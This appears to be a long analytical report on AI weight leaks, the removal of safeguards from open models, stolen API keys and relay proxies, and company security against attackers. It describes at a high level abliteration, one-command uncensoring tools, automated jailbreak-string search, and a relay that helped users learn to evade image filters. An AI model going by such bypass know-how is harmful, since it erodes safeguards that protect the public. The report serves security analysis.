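The leak of OpenAI's first open-weight models since GPT-2 was even less eventful. A few days before the release, developers noticed Hugging Face repositories with names ending in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on accounts whose members included OpenAI staff, according to TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI's open-source AI model release is imminent*. Somebody then deleted the repositories. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released both models under a permissive license. People had mainly seen the names and sizes, so this was closer to a leak of information than of weights.

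An early leak can still do harm. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, reportedly leaked on 4chan in August 2022, and users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. This is a clearer case of harm than any traced to LLaMA. But Stability AI released the same model to everyone about five days later, and people kept using it this way. The leak therefore brought the harm forward by only a few days, and nearly all the harm after that resulted from the decision to release the model.

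| Model | How the weights got out | The maker's plan | Time until anyone could lawfully download something comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Unknown; posted on 4chan | Release to everyone | About five days |
| NovelAI's image model, October 2022 | Intruders copied it | Sell hosted access | Unclear |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Apparently an approved applicant | Approved researchers only | At most four and a half months (Llama 2) |
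| Miqu, January 2024 | A customer's employee | Selected customers only | Less than three months (Llama 3) |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Unknown; posted on 4chan | Release to everyone | A day or less |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Repositories visible too early | Release to everyone | A few days, if anyone got the weights |

Companies took the largest risk with NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu, which they had meant to restrict. LLaMA and Miqu leaked through someone the company had trusted with a copy. Biderman worried about the effect on that trust, and told The Verge that companies will find it harder to release things if people do not respect good-faith attempts to share technology.

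### Removing the safeguards

LLaMA had few safeguards to remove. People can undo the refusal training in newer models by fine-tuning or by a method called abliteration, which needs no examples of harmful answers. Abliteration compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with that on requests it answers, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and suppresses it.

Removing a model's safeguards used to take some expertise. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) studied models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. They found that Heretic, a free tool released in late 2025, reduced the work to a single command. The number of newly uncensored models published each month rose from about 89 before Heretic to about 338 afterwards, and the number of people producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Uncensoring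 a small model now takes only some time on a good graphics card.

Between January 2024 and March 2026, Garcia and colleagues counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per model. For the most part, one group of people strips the safeguards and another makes the copies. Most of those who strip the safeguards published only one model, while three accounts made 52% of the copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of those accounts, but other people's copies of the models still exist.

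Other studies give different totals because they count different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, started from 17,104 models with some connection to uncensoring and counted 1,218 of them as confirmed examples based on their descriptions. Garcia and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort their candidates without checking its decisions by hand, so their figures are also approximate. The growth after Heretic is too large for sorting errors to explain easily.

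Uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests in a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which Garcia and colleagues cite. Even when a small model answers a question about malware, the answer may be poor. About 41% of the models in the 2026 count had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a single gaming graphics card.

Garcia and colleagues also looked for software built on uncensored models and found 1,643 projects on GitHub. They classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning the developer had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or similar purposes. The rest could be used for good or bad ends. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and only nine projects were dedicated malware generators. One developer's hacking assistant had 201 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, and the same developer's malware generator had 25, compared with an average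 of seven per project.

These figures show that people are building criminal tools, most of them with a small audience, but they don't measure how many attacks anyone carried out or whether the tools worked. They also provide little evidence about leaks. Both of that developer's tools ran on an uncensored version of Mixtral, which Mistral had released openly. Criminals can choose from thousands of such models, so they rarely need a stolen one.

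With some leading models, an attacker may not need to remove the safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai between 64% and 100% of the time. They work at Anthropic, a competitor that sells restricted access, but the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, had a similar experience with other models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly hindered its tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers simply asked again a few times.

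If a closed model's weights leaked, its classifiers would probably stay behind on the company's computers, leaving only the trained refusals as a safeguard. A developer can prepare for this by filtering dangerous topics out of the training data, so that the model never learns them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls the evidence for filtering promising but the technical protections for open weights immature overall. Filtering is also hard to apply to hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already knows much of what an attacker needs.

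### Research on LLaMA and its descendants

People who favored openness argued in 2023 that wide access would make models safer, and researchers did learn a good deal from models built from LLaMA. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used Vicuna, a chatbot that other academics had fine-tuned from LLaMA, to search automatically for strings of text that override a model's refusals. The search needed Vicuna's weights because it used the model's internal calculations to decide which words to change. Some of the strings also worked on hosted models, including ChatGPT.

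University researchers could adapt LLaMA without the leak because they could apply to Meta for the weights. The Vicuna team published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so that users would get the original from Meta. The Alpaca team did the same. After Llama 2 came out, nobody had to apply.

The leak mattered more to people like Presser, who had no university affiliation. They found better settings, wrote software for home computers and worked out how to compress models well, and researchers now use much of that work. It is hard to say how much later this work would have come without the leak, but Llama 2 would have given the same people a model to work on by July.

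The research also helps attackers. People who strip safeguards took abliteration from academic work on how refusals arise inside a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors can use open weights to look for flaws in similar closed models, as Zou and colleagues did for research. Leaked weights would be especially useful for this if the company still offered the same model as a hosted service. An attacker could look for jailbreaks on their own copy, where the company could not see the failed attempts, and then use the successful ones on the hosted version.

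### What a leak would add in late 2026

A leak's marginal capability is how much more capable the leaked model is than the best model anyone can legally download. If the difference is small, the leak adds little, no matter how dangerous both models are.

That gap is now a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared closed and downloadable models on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best downloadable model from the US, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

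The gap in hacking ability, which worried Anthropic about Mythos, seems to be somewhat wider.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days (US models: 177 days) |
| Barry, of the research group Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
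| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general and hacking ability | About 6 and 4 months |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used different tests, but their figures for how far open models lag agree fairly well. Mozilla's report covers open models in general. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives a larger figure, partly because of when he measured. The gap grows by a day each day until the next strong open model comes out. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights appeared in November and 93 days behind a month later. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) counted Barry's six to seven months back from late October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, the model in question, in August, when it was only four or five months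 behind.

The Mythos case illustrates how much those months matter. The Discord group had only hosted access. If it had obtained and shared the weights in April 2026, attackers would have had a model that built working attacks by itself when no downloadable model could match it. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing used the following months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. They judge that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind, so a leak of the same Mythos weights today would give attackers much less.

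A leak would add less now because the models people can lawfully download have become more dangerous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, the security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six recent Firefox releases.

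Some people conclude from such results that restricting access is pointless. An article at Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues for fixing systems instead. That may be right over several years, but fixing systems takes time, and Glasswing was meant to provide a few months' head start. Z.ai itself held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks so that security partners could test the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

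Marginal capability can mislead when people apply it to successive releases. Each leaked or open model may add only a little to the one before it and so look harmless, while total capability rises until an amateur can do what once took an expert. The measure is useful for judging how much a particular leak changed, but it cannot show that the level of capability now widely available is safe.

Hardware limits what hobbyists can do with a leaked model at this level. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so it needs about 160 GB of memory at 4 bits, nearly five times as much as the largest LLaMA. Few people have that much memory at home, but a criminal group can rent it, and the experiment on Firefox cost about as much as a laptop. A leak of a very large model would therefore help the typical enthusiast less than the LLaMA leak did, and would help people with money and a specific goal relatively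 more.

All these gaps compare downloadable models with public ones, but this report is about unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its best public one, a leak of the internal model's weights would give attackers a model about nine months ahead of Kimi, and defenders would not have had access to it to prepare.

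## How shared keys and proxies pass access to others

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can still lose control of who uses the model. One person with a working key can give thousands of others access, and to the company they may all look like a single customer.

### From one key to many users

Someone first steals a key or agrees to lend one. That person or a partner then runs a relay, also called a proxy, which is a server that forwards many people's requests to the AI company under that key and sends back the answers. The company can see which account is paying and where the relay is, but not who wrote each request.

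The account's owner gets the bill. AI companies usually charge by the amount of text a model processes and produces. According to Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, many of them set no limit on use and bill at the end of a period, so the owner may not notice anything until the charges are very large. Because the owner pays the relay's largest expense, the relay's operator can charge users very little or nothing.

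Many people who use relays could not easily get access otherwise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) explains that the leading companies do not sell access in some regions and charge more than many students and independent researchers can afford. The companies' terms also forbid customers to resell or share their keys.

### Storm-2139

The best-documented relay belonged to Storm-2139, the network that used stolen keys to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Most of the evidence comes from Microsoft, which is suing the members, so these are allegations rather than court findings.

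According to Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to make prohibited images. Microsoft does not know exactly how the group got all the keys, but it found that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data.

The group offered a program called de3u, which let people generate pictures from typed descriptions with OpenAI's DALL-E, without writing code. The program sent each request to a relay, which passed it to Azure with a stolen key. It also showed users when Azure's filters had rejected a request, which Microsoft says helped the group learn how to get around the filters. Microsoft calls the toolmakers "creators" and the suppliers "providers."

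Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and named four of them the following February. It says Arian Yadegarnia of Iran controlled the de3u website and code, and Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong had a version of the relay for Google's cloud. It links Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam to versions that reached several companies' models. Microsoft also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

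The complaint accuses the defendants of generating thousands of harmful images. Four of the seven end users allegedly made content such as intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. The other three, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, gained access without permission but did not appear to make content that broke Microsoft's rules.

A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. When the court papers became public in January 2025, members turned on one another, according to Microsoft. Some posted the names and photographs of the company's lawyers, and others apparently emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. Those emails are the closest thing in the case to hobbyists warning a company, but they came after the lawsuit, from people with good reason to shift the blame.

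Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals. As of early December 2026, no final judgment in the lawsuit is publicly known.

### The connection with hobbyist forums

Microsoft calls the members cybercriminals, but some of its evidence looks like activity in an online hobby group. Its screenshots show people on an anonymous message board joking about Yadegarnia's real name. The sender of one email to Microsoft's lawyers described a Discord server, a website selling Azure keys and a relay with more than 3,500 users, and accused the operators of lying about donations. Nobody has confirmed the email's claims.

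Graphika's *Character Flaws*, a 2025 study of communities that build role-play chatbots, found similar habits among people with no known part in the case. They exchanged API keys and jailbreaks and helped beginners on 4chan's technology board, Discord and Reddit. Graphika found that the groups making sexual chatbots had formed specifically around bypassing the models' safeguards for erotic play.

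Storm-2139 therefore probably drew many of its users from this world, and perhaps some of its toolmakers. Whether the people who stole the keys began as role-players is much less certain, because the public evidence does not show how any of the named defendants got started. Graphika's study covers chatbots, not image tools, so it is better evidence of a shared culture than of shared members.

### What researchers have measured

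Sysdig, a cloud security company, estimated in 2024 that this kind of theft could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. A few months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 because newer models cost more to run. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that actual charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases seen by Google's threat analysts and its incident-response firm, Mandiant, and that one relay service shifted almost $1 million in costs to one company. Unit 42 also describes losses of nearly $1 million before the victims discovered and contained the theft.

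All these companies sell security services and have an interest in publicizing their worst cases. The typical loss may be much smaller. Charges on Permiso's bait key, for example, came to $3,500.

Thieves can send requests very fast with a working key. In one of the Google cases, they made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. Business Standard (2026) describes an intruder who sent nearly 200,000 in two minutes, or about 1,600 a second. No group of people could type that fast, so software must have sent the requests.

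Thieves often start using an exposed key within minutes, but the heaviest use may come much later. Use of Permiso's key took about 40 days to rise sharply, according to SC Media, so an owner who responded to the first alert would have avoided nearly all the cost. Owners don't always have that long, since Unit 42 has seen other thieves connect exposed credentials to a relay within minutes.

Nobody has a reliable breakdown of what people do with stolen access. Almost all the requests on Permiso's key were sexual role-play, but most came through a single chat service. In the Storm-2139 case, four of seven users allegedly made prohibited images, but Microsoft chose whom to sue. Unit 42 finds that many relay customers are developers who want cheap access. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security firm Bitsight found stolen keys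 powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. None of these sources gives a figure for people testing the models' safety, the use that matters most to the early-warning claim.

Victims often cannot find out what the thieves did. When Permiso ran its experiment, AWS did not record prompts and answers by default, and none of the victims Permiso had investigated had fully turned recording on. Krebs on Security reported that some resellers checked for recording and avoided accounts that had it. A bait key that records everything therefore tends to catch careless thieves, and its logs may understate serious crime.

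### The market in 2026

Much of this access is now sold openly. In ChinaTalk, the researcher Zilan Qian described Chinese relays, known as transfer stations, that sell access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. They advertise on ordinary sites such as the shopping platform Taobao. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a storefront that sold stolen access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% off and accepted PayPal.

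The relay behind the loss of almost $1 million charged about $60 a month for unlimited use. It would have had to sell about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to match the victim's bill, so the victim probably lost far more than the seller earned.

Some relays use no stolen keys. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes operators who buy access abroad and redistribute it, which breaks Anthropic's rules but doesn't cause a third party to be billed. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that sellers exploit free trials as well as stolen logins.

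Relays can also harm their customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, some secretly replace the advertised model with another, and collect users' prompts and the model's answers to sell as training data.

Such substitution makes it hard to judge claims that relays sell unreleased models. In June 2026, people claimed on websites and social media that someone was reselling access to "Claude Oceanus", supposedly a model that Anthropic had given only to red teams. VPN Central's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* notes that Anthropic had neither announced such a model nor confirmed any resale. A seller can put any name on any model, and buyers of an unreleased model would have no public version to compare it with.

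There is no publicly confirmed case of a relay reselling access to an unreleased model. Storm-2139 comes close because Microsoft limited Azure OpenAI to approved customers, but the public could already use DALL-E through OpenAI. Such resale is still technically possible. The first xAI key gave access to private models, and a relay could have passed that access on.

### Relays compared with copied weights

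| | Hosted access through a relay | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it? | The account's owner, the cloud company or the model's maker | Nobody, once copies are public |
| How fast? | Almost at once after someone notices, which can take months | No one can recall every copy |
| Is use logged? | Often, but under the victim's account | Only if the user chooses to |
| Do safeguards still apply? | Yes, unless a user gets past them | Only those trained into the model, which users can remove |

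The relay is easier to control on all four points, but the company's advantage is smaller than the table suggests. Revoking a key cuts off everyone who depends on it, but an operator with a supply of stolen keys can switch to another. Google and Mandiant saw one attacker avoid controls by repeatedly creating and deleting accounts. Microsoft needed a court order to take down the website behind Storm-2139. The relay software is even harder to eliminate because much of it is open source. Unit 42 found that many transfer stations run on a few freely available programs.

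A company that knows about a weakness may still take a while to fix it. The heavy use of Permiso's key came in early August 2024, but according to Wiz, another cloud security firm, AWS did not extend its quarantine to Bedrock until October 2.

Logs don't always help, even when they exist. By default, Azure stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but Microsoft let some approved customers turn this off. Unit 42 warns that a thief with a developer's account may also be able to disable logging. A relay may have better records than the provider. Storm-2139's relay logged prompts and saved the finished pictures, so its operators may have known more about individual users than Microsoft did.

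Azure also ran classifiers on every request and answer, and the group still got thousands of images past them. But Microsoft could tighten those classifiers for everyone at once, including people using stolen keys.

Qian cites Anthropic's report in February 2026 that a single proxy network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts to help Chinese AI labs train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic can close the accounts, but it cannot take back the answers or the abilities another model has learned from them. Qian objects that such reports mischaracterize the market, which mostly serves ordinary developers rather than a handful of labs. That is a good reason not to treat every relay as industrial espionage, but a lab can use a relay built for developers just as easily as they can.

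### Users who only wanted fiction

Defenders of hobbyist relays can fairly reply that most users wanted stories, not help with weapons, and Permiso's logs support this for at least one key. Relays to public models also added little capability, since a user with worse intentions could have opened an account or downloaded an open model.

Strangers paid for this fiction even when it hurt nobody, and some of it was harmful. Storm-2139's pictures showed real celebrities. Graphika found more than 10,000 chatbots that their creators had labeled as sexualized minors or set up for role-play involving them, and some were advertised as working with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

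The bigger problem is that a relay forwards requests regardless of who sent them. Its operator could read the prompts, but rarely knows who the users are and earns nothing by turning them away. Harmless users also make harmful ones harder to find, because a few requests for attack code are easy to miss among 75,000 role-play messages from the same account. The harmless users' subscriptions and donated keys help keep the service running for everyone.

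The risk of misuse also grows with the number of users. If each user independently has a 0.1% chance of seriously misusing access, a relay with the 3,500 users alleged in the email to Microsoft's lawyers has about a 97% chance of at least one serious misuse, though the other users may all be doing something harmless, such as writing romances.

What someone gains from a relay depends on the model. A relay to an ordinary chatbot offers a discount and some anonymity. If a member of the Discord group had shared the Mythos login through a relay, strangers would have gained access to the model's hacking abilities, and they might not have shown the same restraint as the group.

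## What an amateur's access shows about a company's security

The Discord group's access to Claude Mythos Preview is evidence about Anthropic's security, whatever the group's members did with the model. If a few enthusiasts could reach it, people with more skill, more money and worse intentions could have reached it too, and they would have had good reason to keep quiet. This is the best argument for treating hobbyists as an early warning, because it holds even if they discover nothing about the model or behave badly.

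David Lindner made the boldest version of the argument when he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Mythos had "already been breached by China." The only evidence he gave for this claim about a particular government was that hobbyists had gained access. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* concludes more cautiously that there is no guarantee other groups hadn't already got dangerous knowledge out of the model, which is hard to deny.

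### RAND's levels of attackers and security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organization RAND, sorts attackers into five levels and defines a matching security level for each. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 methods that could help someone steal a model's weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the attacker definitions.

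| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation | Access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | None |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | None |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and industrial spies | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | None |
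| 3 | Insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Far less money and expertise | Significant |
| 4 | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | State resources, such as intercepted communications |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

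A system at Security Level 1 can probably stop attackers at level 1, and so on up the scale. RAND defines Security Level 5 more tentatively, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could build such a system yet. A first version of a standard for building one, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in 2026.

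On RAND's scale, each level of attacker by definition has all the abilities of the levels below it, so a state can do anything an amateur can. Lindner's argument assumes this.

The Discord group is hard to assign to a level. Its members spent little and needed no sophisticated attack, which suggests level 1. But RAND's amateurs start with no access to the organization, and this group included a contractor with a login. RAND puts insiders at level 3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate. It also warns that Security Level 2 does not cover insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore keep out a professional hacker with a $10,000 budget and still lose control of a model as Anthropic did. Lindner's description of the group as "some random Discord online forum" leaves out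 the contractor's login, which was the group's most valuable asset.

### The levels companies aim for

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, requires a standard called ASL-3 security. An earlier version of the policy said Anthropic would meet this standard if its weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats covered by the standard, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). ASL-3 then covered less than RAND's similarly named Security Level 3, which includes insiders.

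Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that the company still commits to ASL-3 security but now treats RAND's Security Level 4, which would protect weights from most state operations, as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt stronger measures if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says Security Level 5 is still not possible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version requires protection against insiders and recommends that the industry guard against insiders as senior as the CEO.

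Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies, but these policies describe targets. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, notes that the security levels AI companies have reached are not public.

Anthropic's policy supports Lindner's conclusion but makes his evidence less important. The company does not promise to keep its weights from states, so the public already has reason to think a determined state might get them, even without the Discord group's example.

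### How much an amateur intrusion should change the estimate

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company's security is weak (all the numbers here are invented). Amateurs have a 50% chance of getting in if it is weak and a 2% chance if it is strong. A state that tries has a 90% chance of getting in if it is weak and a 20% chance if it is strong.

It is easiest to imagine 1,000 such companies, of which 300 have weak security and 700 have strong security. Amateurs get into 150 of the weak ones and 14 of the strong ones. If all you know about a company is that amateurs got in, it is one of those 164, and the chance that its security is weak is

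0.3 × 0.5 ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.15 ÷ 0.164 ≈ 91%.

Before the intrusion, the chance that a state could get in was 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. Afterwards, it is 0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.2, or about 84%. On these numbers, the intrusion reveals a lot about the company's security, even if the hobbyists disclose nothing about the model.

The calculation concerns the company's defenses in general. While the hobbyists' route is open, a state that finds it can use it too. The 84% figure matters more once the company has closed that route and wants to know how much to worry about the rest of its defenses.

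Most of the effect comes from assuming that amateurs get into weak companies 25 times as often as strong ones. That ratio may be too high. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts which methods of stealing research ideas each level of attacker could use. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, because these depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. They were rating attacks on research ideas, not on hosted models, but both xAI keys got out through mistakes of this kind. Even a careful company will occasionally make such a mistake if it has many employees and vendors, and somebody will find it if enough people are looking.

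The 20% figure for how often states get past "strong" security may also be much too low if "strong" means roughly what Anthropic commits to.

| Invented assumptions | Chance security is weak, after the intrusion | Chance a state could get in, before | Chance a state could get in, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 91% | 41% | 84% |
| Amateurs get past strong security 20% of the time, not 2% | 52% | 41% | 56% |
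| States get past strong security 70% of the time, not 20% | 91% | 76% | 88% |

In both variations the intrusion is still bad news, but it has much less effect on the estimate of a state's chances of getting in. Someone who already thought a state could probably do so learns little from the hobbyists' success.

By the same arithmetic, a company should take little comfort when no hobbyist gets in. On the original numbers, that would lower the chance that a state could get in only from 41% to 33%. One reason to expect such a small drop is that eight of RAND's 38 attack methods are probably beyond everyone at levels 1 to 3 but within reach of attackers at level 4 or 5. Keeping out every amateur would not test a company's defenses against those eight methods.

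### The contractor's part in the access

The April news reports left unclear whether the contractor's login was supposed to work on Mythos. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, describes what appears to be the same episode. A few contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it on models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos for about two of them. The vendors, the month and the two weeks match the Discord case, although the article mentions several contractors and the April reports mentioned one.

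If this was the same episode, the contractors started with some legitimate access and used a flaw to get more, rather than only sharing what they had. That would be a weakness in Anthropic's permissions as well as in its choice of vendors. It doesn't show that a stranger could have broken in, because an outsider without a job at one of those vendors might never have been in a position to use the flaw.

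This objection is stronger for criminals than for states. A lone hacker with $10,000 can't easily become a contractor at the right firm. An intelligence agency can bribe or threaten someone who already works there, or get its own candidate hired, all of which RAND lists as ways to steal weights. A level 4 operation has a budget of up to $10 million, and one data labeler's cooperation would probably use little of it. The contractor's role is therefore a good reason not to conclude that any competent hacker could have reached Mythos, but a much weaker reason to think China couldn't.

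More direct evidence about outsiders comes from October 2026. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports on a test by Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former DOGE employees. Cathedral worked under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure program, which lets outsiders test the company's systems and report what they find. The startup says its AI agents got into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in less than 12 hours through other vendors' software. They reached salary information, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of these systems, but said the startup had overstated what the findings meant for national security and had not disclosed all its testing. Cathedral's report is still a draft.

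The people at Cathedral are professionals, but their test suggests that amateur intrusions may become weaker evidence that a company was unusually careless. RAND measures attackers by their people, time and money. If a hobbyist can rent software agents that do in an evening what once took a team months, more hobbyists will get past defenses that would have been good enough in 2024. A company would still have just as much reason to improve its defenses after an amateur intrusion.

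### Access to the model and access to the weights

RAND's scale covers the theft of model weights, and the report explicitly excludes the misuse of legitimate access to a hosted model. Applying the scale to the Discord group is useful, but the group did not carry out the kind of attack RAND designed it to assess. According to The Next Web, the contractors did not take weights, reach customer data or breach Anthropic's core networks.

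The defenses that protect a model's weights are largely separate from those that control who can use the model. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic said that employees would need a justification, a colleague's approval and a hardware device to get temporary access to weights. A contractor who guesses a model's address never encounters these checks, so a correct guess is no evidence of how well they work. RAND also assumed that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice than asking the model for a few websites. Anthropic said that the agents in the Cathedral test got into several business systems but did not reach weights or source code.

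However, the two kinds of failure may be related, because the same company manages both sets of defenses. A company that loses track of its vendors' permissions may lose track of other things. RAND also warns that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. The intrusion should therefore raise the estimated risk of weight theft somewhat, but by less than it raises the estimated risk of another unauthorized user on a hosted model.

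Hosted access to Mythos was already serious, because someone who wanted to attack a browser did not need the weights if the model would write the attack on request. According to The Next Web, Mythos also ran on the vendor route without classifiers that block biological requests, which made that route less protected than an ordinary customer's account. Anthropic had said in its 2024 plans that it might adjust safeguards for some partners and compensate by vetting them carefully. This is reasonable for people who need to test a model, but it fails if someone the company has not vetted gets hold of a partner's key, which provides both access to the model and an exemption from some of its safeguards.

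### Whether anyone else got in

Even if a state could have reached Mythos, it may not have done so. If we use the 84% from the worked example and assume an even chance that a particular state tried during the two weeks, the chance that it got in is 42%. That is double the roughly 21% we would have estimated without the evidence from the hobbyists, but still well short of Lindner's certainty.

His best reply would be that successful spies go undetected. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such intruders often stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. The lack of any public report that China used Mythos is therefore weak evidence that it didn't. Anthropic's September report on misuse described no hacking operation that used the model, but it could include only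 what the company had noticed.

Anthropic can test part of Lindner's claim, and only Anthropic has the records to do it. Once it knew which key the contractors had obtained, it could search the requests made with that key for other people who got in the same way. That search can't rule out a state that found its own way in, which Lindner's claim also covers.

### How early the warning was

Anthropic learned of the contractors' access from an outside tip in April, according to The Next Web. The company contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. If this was the Discord group, its access ended in April, which news coverage at the time did not establish.

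The article does not identify the source of the tip. Most likely, Bloomberg asked Anthropic for comment after a member of the group talked to its reporter. In that case, the group had access to Mythos for about two weeks before Anthropic found out, and for at most an hour and a half afterwards. If the member had said nothing, the access might have continued for weeks.

The hobbyists' access became a warning only because one of them wanted to talk about it. The argument that states could get in if hobbyists could depends on the company or the public hearing about the hobbyists. Access by a more secretive group would have been just as strong a sign of weak security, but nobody would have seen it. Disclosure rules can affect how soon a company tells the public or the government about such an incident, but a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

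Cathedral's test went better for Anthropic, whose monitoring flagged some of the activity before the startup reported it. Anthropic cut off Cathedral's access the same day. Its monitoring hadn't necessarily improved since April, because agents working their way through HR software may look much stranger than a request for a website made with a contractor's key.

### What the company can learn

The most useful lesson for Anthropic is that guessing a model's address should achieve nothing if the company checks, for every request, whether that person may use that model. The contractors' key worked on models unrelated to their jobs, so either this check was missing or the flaw got around it. Less predictable names would have slowed the group down, but the key would still have worked once someone learned them.

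The second lesson is that a company can look for unauthorized access by comparing the models each key is calling with the ones its owner has been assigned, and investigating any that don't match. This works even though it is hard to tell a hobbyist's website from an evaluator's by reading the requests. Anthropic's 2024 plans also included decoys, such as fake model weights, to catch intruders. Similarly, a decoy address that followed the company's naming pattern, but that no employee or partner had reason to use, would reveal people who were guessing.

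Vendors' security needs attention too. The Next Web described the episode in April as a failure of vendor security as much as of Anthropic's control over its model, because the group had exploited the gap between the two companies' protections. RAND expects a company at Security Level 3 to have suppliers about as secure as itself. Lindner advised companies to restrict access to their most important systems more tightly. That would help here if data labelers could reach only the models they were labeling for.

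Anthropic could learn very little about how dangerous Mythos is from a group that used it only to build simple websites. Logs of those requests don't show how often the model would refuse to write an attack, or how good the attack would be. They also reveal little about what unauthorized users want, since people hiding an interest in attacks could make the same requests as people with no such interest.

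## How jailbreak communities find and spread bypasses

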